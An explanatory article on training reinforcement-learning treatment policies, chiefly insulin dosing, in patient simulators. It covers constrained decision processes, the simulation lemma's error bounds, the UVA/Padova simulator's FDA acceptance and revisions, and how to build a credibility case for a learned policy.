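# Safe reinforcement learning for treatment decisions in validated patient simulators

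## Why treatment policies are learned on simulated patients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves a decision rule by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a score for what followed, and adjusts the rule so that actions with good scores become more likely. Medicine is an obvious candidate for the method because treatment often consists of repeated decisions whose effects are delayed and change the conditions for the next decision. The rule, called a policy, maps what is known about a patient to a treatment action. Statisticians, who studied such rules well before the current wave of machine learning, call them dynamic treatment regimes. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, surveys applications from sepsis and mechanical ventilation to glucose control and cancer, and finds many policies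 but little evidence that using them helps patients.

Much of that imbalance arises because nobody may use a policy on patients until somebody has shown that it is safe, and the direct way to show that is to use it on patients. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in *EpiCare*. A version of this problem arises with new drugs too, but reinforcement learning makes it worse because the algorithm learns by trying things. It learns what eight units of insulin do to a person with an already normal glucose level by giving that person eight units.

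Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that a program can learn to act almost optimally in a reasonable number of steps. Their program starts with "balanced wandering", which means it takes an arbitrary action in any situation it hasn't met before, and the action it has tried least often when it returns to that situation. This is a sensible way to explore a maze, but choosing treatments this way could easily put someone with diabetes in hospital. Hargrave and colleagues compare this kind of exploration in the clinic to enrolling a patient in a trial without consent.

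Zhao notes that researchers do randomise low-risk interventions on real people, such as phone messages that encourage physical activity, where a bad choice briefly annoys the user. But for insulin, anaesthetics or chemotherapy, trial and error has to be done without real patients.

### One insulin decision

A woman with type 1 diabetes, whose pancreas no longer makes insulin, must decide how much to inject before a lunch containing 60 grams of carbohydrate. A sensor under her skin shows her glucose at 150 mg/dL and rising, and some of the insulin she took at breakfast is still working.

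In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, her *state* is everything about her that bears on what happens next: her glucose, the insulin still active, the food still in her gut, how sensitive her body is to insulin today. The *action* is the dose, say five units. The *transition* is the move to a new state five minutes later, and it comes with probabilities, since the same dose at the same glucose level does not always produce the same result. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, for instance 1 if her glucose lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL and 0 if it does not. The *policy* is the rule that picks the dose. And the *value* of a state is the total reward she can expect from that state onwards if the policy makes all the later decisions:

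$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here π is the policy, *s* the state, *a* the action, *R* the reward, and *H* the horizon, or number of steps. A day of five-minute steps has *H* = 288, so with the reward above, the value is the expected number of steps she spends in range. For problems without a natural end, researchers usually multiply the reward at step *t* by γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

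The difference between reward and value matters a great deal for insulin, which goes on working for hours. Too large a dose at lunch can earn a perfect reward for the first hour and a dangerous low at three o'clock. A learning algorithm has to trace the low back to lunch. Many algorithms do this by keeping an estimate, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards. After every step they move the estimate towards

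$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the best estimated value on offer in the next state *s′*. With enough repetitions the bad news from three o'clock travels backwards, step by step, until it lowers the estimate for the lunchtime dose. "Enough repetitions" is the expensive part, and the reason the method needs a patient who can have the same lunch many thousands of times.

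States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a real patient, this holds only if the state contains enough information about the body, and no sensor provides enough. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a diabetes simulator that reproduces this difficulty. Their policy receives fourteen numbers derived from sensor readings, insulin still active and past meals, but not the virtual patient's insulin sensitivity or rates of absorption and clearance. Researchers call such a problem partially observable and usually address it by giving the policy a stretch of recent history instead of a single reading.

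### Keeping safety out of the reward

So far the algorithm's only instruction is to collect reward. Subtracting a penalty for every step with glucose below 70 mg/dL (hypoglycaemia, which can cause confusion, seizures and, at worst, death) would discourage hypoglycaemia but not rule it out. A policy that allows an hour of hypoglycaemia may still earn more total reward if it gains several more hours in range. For the same reason, Zhao advises against writing any clinical exclusion only as a large negative reward.

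A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps a second account. Alongside the reward *R* it has a cost *C* and a limit *d*, and the task becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most *d*. If the cost is 1 for each step below 70 mg/dL and 0 otherwise, the horizon is one day, and there is no discounting, the second sum is the expected number of low steps in a day. If the designers want no more than 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL, they set *d* to 4% of the day's 288 five-minute steps, which is about 11.5 steps, or just under an hour.

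A policy can no longer make up for breaching the limit by increasing time in range. However, the limit applies to the average across patients. If a policy keeps 97 out of 100 people free of hypoglycaemia and leaves the other three below 70 all day, the expected cost is 3% of the day, which satisfies a 4% limit. Zhao argues that limits on expected cost may not be enough where a rare violation is severe, and that clinical use may need checks on individual actions and a clinician with the authority to overrule the policy. A program that blocks an unsafe action just before it is carried out is called a shield.

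The meaning of the constraint also depends on how a research team defines *C*. Kwon and colleagues score a two-hour forecast of glucose after each action, weighting lows more heavily than highs, and add penalties for intervening too often, rather than just counting low readings. A policy that satisfies the constraint in their simulator has kept this combined score within its limit. They checked the score against standard clinical measures, but it is not identical to any of them.

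### Three places to get experience

If the algorithm cannot train on real patients, it can instead learn from a simulator based on physiology, a simulator fitted to patient records, or the records themselves.

A physiological simulator is a set of equations, usually differential equations, for processes that scientists understand reasonably well, such as how carbohydrate passes from the gut into the blood, how insulin spreads from the injection site and how tissue takes up glucose. Each choice of parameters represents one virtual patient. *DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assembled four mathematical simulators, for chemotherapy, radiotherapy, type 1 diabetes and sepsis, and tested each trained policy on 5,000 simulated courses of treatment, which required only computing time. But the equations contain only what somebody wrote into them. Luo and colleagues list the usual omissions: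 measurement noise, missing values, variables that no clinician can observe, and differences between people in how they absorb a drug and respond to it. The last omission makes scores especially hard to interpret. If every virtual patient has the same parameters, a high score may mean that the algorithm has learned how to dose patients in general, or only that it has learned how to dose that one patient. When Luo and colleagues added noise and patient variability to the simulators, performance fell by varying amounts and some algorithms never settled on a usable policy.

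For the many conditions that lack good equations, researchers can train a neural network on hospital records to predict a patient's next state from the current state and the treatment, then train the policy on the network's predictions. This requires far less physiological theory but relies far more on the data. Luo and colleagues warn of poor coverage, bias and large errors outside the range of the training data. The last problem is easy to overlook because a network returns a plausible-looking number for any input, including a combination of drugs that no doctor in the records ever gave. Confounding is another problem because, as Zhao notes, the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that the record captures only in part. A network trained on such data may predict that a strong drug raises the risk of death, when the severity of the illness accounts for both the use of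 the drug and the deaths.

The distinction also matters for regulation. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), which presents guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sorts models into first-principles models, data-driven models and hybrids of the two. The guidance covers first-principles models and the first-principles components of hybrids, but not standalone data-driven models, so it does not provide a way to establish the credibility of a neural network trained on intensive-care records.

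The remaining option is to learn directly from patient records without a simulator, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning. The data come from real patients, so there is no simulation error. But the records do not show what would have happened under a dose that the doctor did not give. Researchers also have to estimate the finished policy's results from treatment that followed other rules, a procedure called off-policy evaluation, which is itself difficult. A more cautious alternative is to imitate the doctors, which avoids some of these problems by keeping the policy close to what they already did.

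There may also be too few patient records to learn a good policy from. Hargrave and colleagues gave their offline algorithms 131,072 treatment episodes for each of eight artificial diseases, and the better algorithms outperformed a simulated standard of care. This advantage did not appear to hold with the small or moderate amounts of data typical of healthcare today. They could find this out only because they used a simulator, in which they knew the true effect of every treatment and could test the learned policies. Simulated patients are therefore useful even to researchers who intend to learn policies from records.

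In practice, the three approaches overlap. Modellers use measurements from real people to set the parameters of physiological equations, and the same hospital dataset can be used to train a simulator and to test the policy learned in it. It is therefore useful to check how a study estimates the effects of untried treatments. A physiological simulator calculates them from its equations, while a fitted simulator relies on its network to extrapolate. Hospital records contain no data on these effects, so an algorithm that learns directly from the records must either guess them or avoid untried treatments.

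### Verified is not validated

Engineers distinguish between verifying a simulator and validating it, because these are separate checks and passing one doesn't imply passing the other. Articles about this work often use "verified" loosely to mean that somebody has checked the simulator.

Verification, as Pathmanathan describes it, checks whether the developers implemented the mathematical model correctly in software and estimates the size of the numerical error. It uses no patient data. A typical check on a glucose simulator is to halve the equation solver's time step and see whether the predicted curve changes. If it does, the original curve partly reflected numerical error.

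Validation tests whether the model represents the world accurately. Here, that means giving real people a measured meal and a measured dose, recording their glucose, and comparing the recording with the prediction. A simulator can pass verification and still fail validation, because a program can solve the wrong equations precisely. A team can also tune the parameters of a faulty program until its output fits one set of measurements, and the fault then appears only under different conditions. For that reason, fitting a model to data (calibration) is weaker evidence than predicting data that was not used in the fitting, and the FDA framework lists the two separately.

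A model is always validated for a particular use. The framework begins with a question of interest, which must be about the real world rather than the model, and a context of use, which defines the model's role and scope in answering that question. More evidence is needed when the decision relies more heavily on the model or when a wrong decision would do more harm. *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (2026) sets out nine steps for validating a simulated lung for a stated use, including checks of code and calculations, calibration, bench tests, and comparisons with living subjects and whole populations. Completing these steps for one kind of ventilator test does not qualify a lung model for training a policy that sets ventilators on its own.

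Learning a treatment policy requires more of a simulator than most other uses do, for two reasons. First, the simulator has to predict what would happen to the same patient under different treatments, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. If a patient took five units of insulin at lunch, nobody can measure what her glucose would have been that afternoon had she taken seven. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) concludes that, for simulators that track an individual person, verification and validation are essential but cannot by themselves prove that a prediction for the alternative treatment is causally correct. Second, a new policy changes which states occur. A modeller may have validated the simulator on people who received the usual treatment and whose glucose stayed within the usual range. An unusual policy takes patients into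 states where the simulator was compared with little or no data. Zhao regards the distance between a new policy and past practice as a sign of how much of the proposed treatment remains untested. This seems right, and it makes it harder to use reinforcement learning to discover new treatments.

### How far a simulator's guarantee reaches

When a training algorithm solves the constrained problem, the policy's expected cost is below *d*. This is proved only for the simulator, because the expectation is taken over the simulator's transition probabilities. Under a real patient's transition probabilities, the expected cost would be a different number, and the proof does not show that it is below *d*.

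A policy that is safe for the patients it was trained on can be unsafe for others, even when all of them are simulated. Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight safety-constrained algorithms on one group of virtual patients, then tested them on others from the same simulator, which had the same equations but different parameters. Policies that had met the safety requirement in training often violated it on the new patients. Kwon and colleagues call the guarantees of such training "distribution-dependent".

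The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's predicted return, given the error in the simulator. It comes from the same paper by Kearns and Singh that introduced balanced wandering. Their algorithm plans inside a partial model that it builds as it explores, so they needed to know how accurate the model has to be. They proved that if every transition probability and every average reward in the model is close enough to the truth, any policy's return in the model is close to its return in reality (in their undiscounted version, any policy whose average reward settles within the horizon). Later authors found it more convenient to measure the error in the next-state distribution as a whole. The version below does so with *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the total variation is 0.001, the simulator's probability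 for any event in the next state, such as the patient's glucose being below 70, is off by at most 0.001.

Suppose a real patient and a simulated one start in the same state and follow the same policy. Let *e* be the largest total variation distance between their next-state distributions, over all states and actions. For any state and action, the two distributions share at least 1 − *e* of their probability. We can therefore pair the random draws so that both patients move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − *e*. While they are in the same state, they receive the same treatment and incur the same cost. The probability that their states differ at some point in the first *t* steps is at most *t* times *e*.

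After they part, assume the worst: the real patient has a cost of 1 at every step and the simulated patient a cost of 0. Then the expected costs at step *t* differ by at most *te*. At the very first step (*t* = 0) they do not differ at all, since both start in the same place. Adding up over the horizon gives

$$|J - \hat{J}| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,e \;=\; e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

where *J* is the policy's expected total cost in the real patient and *Ĵ* its expected total cost in the simulator. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the same bound in a different way. Their formula has a 4 where this one has a 2, only because they measure the error by a quantity that is twice the total variation. The general lemma also has a term for mistakes in the reward or cost function; *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*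 (2023), for example, splits the gap step by step into transition errors and reward errors. That term drops out here, because "1 if glucose is below 70" is a definition and the simulator cannot get it wrong.

The square of *H* is important because a longer horizon adds more errors and gives each one more time to cause harm. An error at breakfast can affect the whole day, while an error at bedtime can affect almost none of it.

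For insulin, a day has 288 five-minute steps, and 288 × 287 / 2 is 41,328. Even if the simulator is wrong by no more than one part in a thousand at each step, the bound is about 41 steps, or nearly three and a half hours of possible hypoglycaemia that did not occur in the simulator. This exceeds the limit of 11.5 steps, so even a policy that keeps virtual patients entirely free of hypoglycaemia is not guaranteed to meet the limit in a real patient. Bringing the bound down to 11.5 steps would require an error per step below 0.00028, and would leave no room for any hypoglycaemia in the simulator.

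Could a cleverer proof rescue the guarantee? Only slightly. The sum above overcounts, because two patients who have already parted cannot part again. Lobel and Parr keep track of the share of probability that still overlaps, which is at least (1 − *e*) to the power *t* after *t* steps, and this turns the bound into

$$H - \frac{1 - (1-e)^H}{e}$$

For the insulin example, the tighter bound is about 37.7 steps instead of 41.3. It cannot be improved further, because there are cases that reach it exactly. Lobel and Parr give an example with only two states for the discounted version of the problem. Translated to diabetes, a simulated person whose glucose is in range stays in range forever, while the real person has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of dropping below 70 and never coming back up. Longer time steps do not help either. With hourly decisions, *H* falls to 24, but each step covers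 twelve of the old ones and its error can be up to twelve times as large, so the bound stays at about 14% of the day.

### Worst cases and likely cases

People with low glucose usually recover because they eat something, the liver releases sugar, and a sensible policy sees the low reading and withholds insulin. The bound ignores this and assumes that the first discrepancy between patient and simulator is permanent and has the worst possible consequences. It also uses the worst error anywhere in the state space, including states that the policy never enters. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) starts from the exact expression behind the lemma, in which the gap is the expected sum of the one-step errors along the path that the policy takes in the real system. Even large simulator errors at glucose levels above 400 add nothing to this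 sum if the policy keeps everyone below 250. Errors of opposite sign cancel, and an error that does not affect later outcomes contributes nothing.

The bound is useless, however, for the large class of simulators that use purely deterministic equations. Total variation measures how much two distributions overlap, but not how far apart their values are. If such a simulator predicts exactly 121 mg/dL for a person whose glucose turns out to be 120, its prediction has no overlap with the truth, so *e* equals 1 and the bound allows an error of nearly the entire day. The figure of 0.001 makes sense for a simulator that returns probabilities, for example over bands of glucose. Smooth equations need a measure that counts a small miss as a small error, and Lobel and Parr cite related work of that kind.

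Errors that do not cancel are more worrying. Suppose the simulator gives the patient in the lunch example a lower insulin sensitivity than she really has. Every dose then lowers her glucose further than predicted, whether at lunch, in the afternoon or overnight. Checks on a whole group of patients can miss this completely. If the simulator underestimates sensitivity for half the group and overestimates it for the other half, the average error can be near zero even though the predictions for each patient are consistently wrong in one direction.

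Training a policy in a simulator can make the simulator's errors more harmful. An optimiser compares many policies by their simulated results and keeps the best one, which favours policies whose results the simulator overestimates. The errors affecting the selected policy are therefore unlikely to be representative of the simulator's errors overall. In Lobel and Parr's analysis, the policy that performs best in the simulator can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the error bound for a single fixed policy, because the simulator may underestimate the truly best policy and overestimate the selected one.

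## The diabetes simulator accepted by the FDA

Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator, a computer model of type 1 diabetes, to test closed-loop insulin delivery. In a closed-loop system, or artificial pancreas, a program reads a glucose sensor and sets an insulin pump without waiting for the patient. In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of such programs. Many researchers have since used it, or a copy of it, to train insulin policies. Trials in patients later exposed an important error in the model, and its developers published their changes.

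### From lunch to blood glucose

The simulator that Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009) describe in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* joins a model of the body to models of a sensor and a pump. If the woman from the lunch example were a virtual patient, her 60 grams of carbohydrate would pass through a stomach with two compartments, one for solid food and one for liquid, and then through a gut with one. Visentin (2016), who worked on the simulator for a doctorate in Padova, sets out the equations in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*. With *Q* for the glucose in each compartment and a dot for its rate of change, the meal follows

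$$\dot Q_{\text{solid}} = -k_{\text{gri}}\,Q_{\text{solid}}, \qquad \dot Q_{\text{liquid}} = k_{\text{gri}}\,Q_{\text{solid}} - k_{\text{empt}}\,Q_{\text{liquid}}, \qquad \dot Q_{\text{gut}} = k_{\text{empt}}\,Q_{\text{liquid}} - k_{\text{abs}}\,Q_{\text{gut}}$$

The whole meal starts as solid food. Each *k* is the fraction of a compartment's contents that moves on per minute, and the stomach's emptying rate also depends on how full it is. Most of what leaves the gut reaches the blood.

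The insulin starts under the skin, where its molecules cling together in clusters. The model has one compartment for clusters and one for single molecules, and insulin enters the blood from both at different speeds. Two more equations keep the account of glucose:

$$\dot G_p = \text{EGP} + R_a - U_{ii} - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t, \qquad \dot G_t = k_1 G_p - k_2 G_t - U_{id}$$

*G<sub>p</sub>* is the glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange with it quickly, and *G<sub>t</sub>* is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle. The liver (EGP) and the meal (*R<sub>a</sub>*) add glucose. The brain and red blood cells use a constant amount (*U<sub>ii</sub>*), and the kidneys excrete some (*E*) when the level is very high. Insulin lowers glucose by reducing the liver's output and raising uptake in muscle and fat (*U<sub>id</sub>*). Both effects lag behind the insulin level in the blood.

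A policy receives readings from a simulated sensor rather than *G<sub>p</sub>* itself. The readings lag behind blood glucose because real sensors measure glucose in the fluid between cells, and consecutive errors tend to be in the same direction. Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors in 28 patients. About 67% of simulated readings and 69% of real ones fell within 10 mg/dL of the true value, and the two error distributions did not differ significantly in a statistical test. The simulated pump delivers insulin in discrete steps, as two commercial pumps did.

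### Where the virtual patients came from

The model of a person with diabetes has 26 free parameters, and the full simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Earlier diabetes models mostly described an average patient, so they were little help in judging whether a controller is safe for unusually sensitive people.

Estimating so many parameters from blood samples is difficult because different combinations can produce nearly the same glucose curve. For example, slow absorption of a meal can produce a curve much like that of fast absorption with a stronger insulin effect. The Padova group addressed this problem with data from 204 people who had eaten a meal containing a glucose tracer while two other tracers were infused into a vein. As Visentin explains, the tracers gave separate estimates of how fast the meal entered the blood, how much glucose the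 liver made and how much the tissues used. The modellers could then fit each process separately, calculate the averages and correlations of the parameters across the 204 people, and draw new virtual patients at random from the resulting distribution.

None of the 204 adults in the tracer study had diabetes. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes how the developers adapted the model to type 1 diabetes. They replaced the pancreas's insulin with insulin from outside the body, kept the healthy group's variation between people, and shifted some averages, for example by raising the liver's basal output of glucose. To simulate adolescents and children, they shifted the averages again, making adolescents less sensitive to insulin than adults and children more sensitive. The virtual children therefore depend on two sets of assumptions, one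 about diabetes and one about age, added to data from healthy adults.

Kovatchev and colleagues checked the simulator against data from people with diabetes. The virtual patients reproduced the spread of correction factors (how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose) in children and adults, glucose traces from children in a sensor trial, and traces from adults in whom clinicians had induced moderate hypoglycaemia. However, Visentin writes that when the doctoral project began, nobody had validated the simulator against clinical data from people with type 1 diabetes. The two accounts probably use different definitions of validation. It is easier to show that virtual patients resemble a diabetic population than to give them the same meals and doses as particular patients and compare the results.

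### What the FDA accepted in 2008

The developers asked the FDA to let them use the simulator in place of animal trials before testing closed-loop control on people. The agency agreed, and in January 2008 the simulator's documentation became master file MAF 1521. In April the FDA granted a closed-loop trial an investigational device exemption, which permits testing an unapproved device on patients. According to Kovatchev and colleagues, the application relied solely on simulated tests of the algorithm's safety and effectiveness.

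They argued against animal trials because a few animals cannot represent the differences between people, and because a simulator allows tests that nobody could carry out on a living subject. In one such test, an insulin pump jams at its maximum rate and empties its 300-unit reservoir. A virtual patient who is very sensitive to insulin and starts at 110 mg/dL reaches 70 after 37.5 minutes, while one with low sensitivity takes more than two hours. A designer can use these times to decide how quickly an alarm has to sound.

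Human trials soon followed. *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) reports on 20 adults in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier. The team had designed the control algorithm entirely on the 300 virtual patients, in less than six months. Each adult spent 22 hours in hospital twice, once choosing doses under a physician's supervision and once with the algorithm choosing them for 14.5 of those hours. With the algorithm, night-time hypoglycaemia fell from 23 episodes to 5, and the share of the night spent between 70 and 140 mg/dL rose from 64% to 78%. This is good evidence that simulation can produce a useful controller, although this one used model-predictive control rather than learning by trial and error. In model-predictive control, a program forecasts glucose with a model and chooses the doses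 that give the best forecast.

The FDA accepted the simulator only for preclinical testing, the work done before a device reaches people, and the acceptance did not remove the need for clinical trials. Kovatchev and colleagues called it "premature" to claim that the simulator had an FDA approval label. They saw the simulator as a way to discard poor controllers and test extreme situations, but warned that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. Dalla Man and colleagues wrote that the FDA had accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor only for scenarios with a single meal. They cautioned that users can simulate several meals, but the results would not be realistic.

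### Too little hypoglycaemia

As closed-loop trials multiplied, they showed that real patients had far more hypoglycaemia than the virtual patients did. In *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*, Visentin and colleagues (2014) give this as the reason for revising the simulator. The earlier comparison with induced hypoglycaemia had not revealed the problem because it tested the shape of the glucose curve after clinicians had deliberately lowered a patient's glucose, not how often a controller would do so by accident.

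The discrepancy is compatible with the good results in the 20 adults. A simulator may rank controllers correctly while understating how often all of them cause hypoglycaemia, and the ranking is enough to choose which controller to try first. A constrained Markov decision process needs the absolute rate, because the training algorithm compares the expected amount of hypoglycaemia with a fixed limit. If patients have twice as many low readings as the simulator predicts, a policy that keeps simulated patients below 70 mg/dL for exactly the permitted 4% of the day would keep real patients there for 8%.

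The 2013 version changed the physiology in two places. First, in some experiments insulin had worked more strongly as glucose fell, and the old equations left this out. Dalla Man and colleagues rewrote the uptake of glucose by muscle and fat as

$$U_{id} = \frac{\left[V_{m0} + V_{mx}\,X\,(1 + r_1 \cdot \text{risk})\right] G_t}{K_{m0} + G_t}$$

where *X* is the delayed action of insulin, *V<sub>mx</sub>* the person's sensitivity to it, and *V<sub>m0</sub>*, *K<sub>m0</sub>* and *r*₁ further parameters. The *risk* term is zero at or above the person's usual fasting glucose, grows as glucose drops below it, and stays constant below 60 mg/dL. The same insulin therefore pulls glucose down faster once it is already low. Second, the developers added glucagon, a hormone that opposes the fall by making the liver release sugar. Because this defence weakens over years of diabetes, every virtual patient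 also received a duration of illness.

They also lowered the average fasting glucose of the virtual patients from about 140 to about 120 mg/dL, the typical target in their recent trials. The lowest adult value in the 2008 population was 122. Starting at 120 instead of 140 puts a patient 50 mg/dL above the threshold for hypoglycaemia rather than 70, so this change alone should produce more lows. Dalla Man and colleagues do not separate its effect from that of the new physiology.

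To check the new uptake term, they used data from 32 patients in whom clinicians had steadily lowered glucose to 50 mg/dL. They fitted a simpler model with the same risk term to the readings down to 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the lower readings. The predictions were too low, as they expected, because this model contained no hormonal defence. But an exaggerated risk term would also have made the predictions too low, so the test supports the new equation only weakly.

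In a more informative test, Visentin and colleagues compared the simulator with clinical trial data from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each adult had spent two 22-hour periods in hospital, one on their usual pump therapy and one partly under closed-loop control. In each period they ate a dinner with about 71 grams of carbohydrate and a breakfast with about 53, which gave 96 glucose traces in total. The researchers gave all 100 virtual adults the same meals and insulin as the real patient, and looked for the virtual adult whose glucose moved through the low, normal and high ranges most like the patient's. They judged the agreement with an error grid, which grades differences between two glucose curves by their clinical importance. The 2013 version of the simulator reproduced the frequency of hypoglycaemia in the trial well, and its summary measures of glucose control were similar to the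 patients'.

The paper concludes that the virtual adults represent the patients in such a trial. That seems fair, but picking the best match from 100 candidates after seeing the data is much easier than predicting how a given patient will respond. The matching shows that each patient resembles at least one virtual adult. The comparison also included no adolescents or children, whose parameters rest on the most assumptions.

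### Breakfast, lunch and dinner

In both the 2008 and the 2013 versions, a virtual patient given the same starting conditions, meal and dose has the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Visentin tested this assumption on 47 patients who had each completed three 23-hour hospital stays with dinner, breakfast and lunch. The model described their glucose well only if absorption and insulin sensitivity could change from meal to meal. Patients absorbed breakfast faster than the other meals, and their insulin sensitivity varied over the day without a common pattern.

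A tracer experiment in 20 patients provided the data for a new version of the simulator. On average, the patients were less sensitive to insulin at breakfast than later in the day, although the difference was not statistically significant in such a small group. Visentin sorted the patients into seven daily patterns of insulin sensitivity, estimated how common each pattern was, and assigned one to every virtual patient. The updated simulator then showed higher glucose after breakfast than after other meals, as the 20 patients had. Because the patterns came from these same patients, the agreement is closer to calibration than to validation.

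*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026), a review, describes the resulting 2017 version, which also includes several types of insulin and the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn. According to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec 100 U/mL in Type 1 Diabetes*, the daily patterns extend the simulator's validity from one meal to several. However, *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* describes the commercial version 3.2 as having 33 virtual patients and no daily change in insulin sensitivity.

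### The open copy

Most people who train insulin policies use *Simglucose*, a Python rewrite of the simulator's 2008 version (Xie, 2018), instead of the original. It has 30 virtual patients, ten from each age group. It is free and has the standard interface through which reinforcement learning software sends an action and receives the next state and reward. The original runs inside the commercial package Matlab, and *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2024) gives the restrictions of that setting as the reason for choosing an open version.

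Xie describes the program as an implementation of the "FDA-approved" simulator "for research purpose only", and the download page still had this wording in May 2026. Users have tended to repeat "FDA-approved" and omit "for research purpose only". *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) trains a policy with Simglucose and states that the UVA/Padova simulator is the only diabetes simulator with FDA approval, that it can replace animal tests of new treatment strategies, and that its clinical relevance and reliability are extremely high. The experiment used ten virtual adults and ten virtual children. The forecasting paper also uses "approved". *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients using deep reinforcement learning* (2022) uses the more careful term "accepted".

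The difference matters partly because the copy may not behave like the original. The copy may contain a typing error in one of the 26 parameters, solve the equations less accurately or handle the sensor differently, and the FDA's review of the original would not reveal any of this. Running both programs on the same meals and doses and comparing the curves could show whether they behave alike.

Even a perfect copy would reproduce the 2008 model, which produces too little hypoglycaemia. The 2008 and 2013 virtual populations also differ in how much insulin they need. The average virtual adult took one unit for every 10.5 grams of carbohydrate in 2008 and one for every 15.9 grams in 2013, so a 60-gram lunch required 5.7 units in the older version and 3.8 in the newer one. Part of the difference comes from a new definition of the carbohydrate-to-insulin ratio and from lighter virtual adults, but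 a policy cannot correct for this because it learns the doses that suit the patients it trains on.

Reinforcement learning also uses the simulator in a way that the FDA did not assess in 2008. The developers had asked whether the model was good enough to test a controller designed by engineers. Training a policy in the simulator favours doses that work better there than they would in real patients. If hypoglycaemia is too rare in the model, the policy will drift towards large doses that look safer than they are. In the early versions, a virtual patient's insulin sensitivity also stayed constant over time, so a policy that sees a stretch of past readings can work out the sensitivity at dinner and rely on the same value at breakfast. This may lead to the wrong dose in a real patient, whose sensitivity changes.

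### Building a case for one insulin policy

A team that wants to rely on a simulator today can follow a general procedure that did not exist in 2008. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its V&V 40 standard in 2018, and the FDA built on it in its guidance on the credibility of computational models, which it finalized in November 2023. Pathmanathan (2024) outlines this history in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*. The guidance, which the FDA still listed as final in April 2026, has nine steps. Suppose a team has trained an insulin policy and wants to know whether it can begin a small hospital trial.

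The first step is to write down a specific question, such as whether the policy will keep adults with type 1 diabetes below the 4% limit for hypoglycaemia during a supervised 24-hour stay with three meals. Asking only whether the policy is safe would be too broad.

The team next defines the context of use. It might plan to simulate the stay for a population of virtual adults, with sensor and pump errors, and to use the time below 70 mg/dL as its only evidence for starting the trial. This plan already rules out Simglucose and both early versions of the original, because the FDA accepted a single-meal scenario, which doesn't cover a day with three meals.

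In the third step, the team assesses model risk, which is the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. The simulator strongly influences the decision here because the team has no other evidence. Severe hypoglycaemia can kill, but a physician at the bedside with intravenous glucose makes death unlikely. If the team later proposed that patients use the same policy at home, the model risk would rise even if the code stayed the same.

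The fourth step is to choose the evidence. Pathmanathan lists eight kinds, which for this policy could look as follows.

| Kind of evidence | Example for the insulin policy |
|---|---|
| Code verification | The team's program returns the known solution for simple test cases |
| Calibration | The model fits the data from which the developers estimated its parameters |
| Bench validation | The simulated pump delivers the same amounts as the real pump in a laboratory |
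| Validation in living subjects | Predicted glucose matches measured glucose after known meals and doses |
| Population-based validation | Virtual and real adults have similar rates of hypoglycaemia |
| Emergent behaviour | The model shows an effect that nobody wrote into it: Kovatchev and colleagues saw one common type of controller cause lows a few hours after meals, as it had in patients |
| Plausibility | The equations agree with what physiologists know about glucose and insulin |
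| Calculation checks under the conditions of use | Halving the time step changes nothing, even at the policy's largest doses |

A submission does not need all eight, but the FDA recommends results on the code and on numerical error, and some evidence that the model reproduces real behaviour.

The fifth step is to define grades of thoroughness for each piece of evidence and choose a target grade that fits the model risk. Pathmanathan, for example, grades a bench test by the number of samples. For a learned policy, the most important grade is for what V&V 40 calls applicability, which is how closely the validation conditions resemble those of the intended use. To measure this, the team can run the policy in the simulator, record the glucose level, active insulin and dose at every decision, and count how many of these combinations also occurred in the trials that validated the model. If the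 policy gives eight units in a situation where no trial patient received more than five, the validation does not apply to that decision, however well the simulated curves matched the trial data elsewhere.

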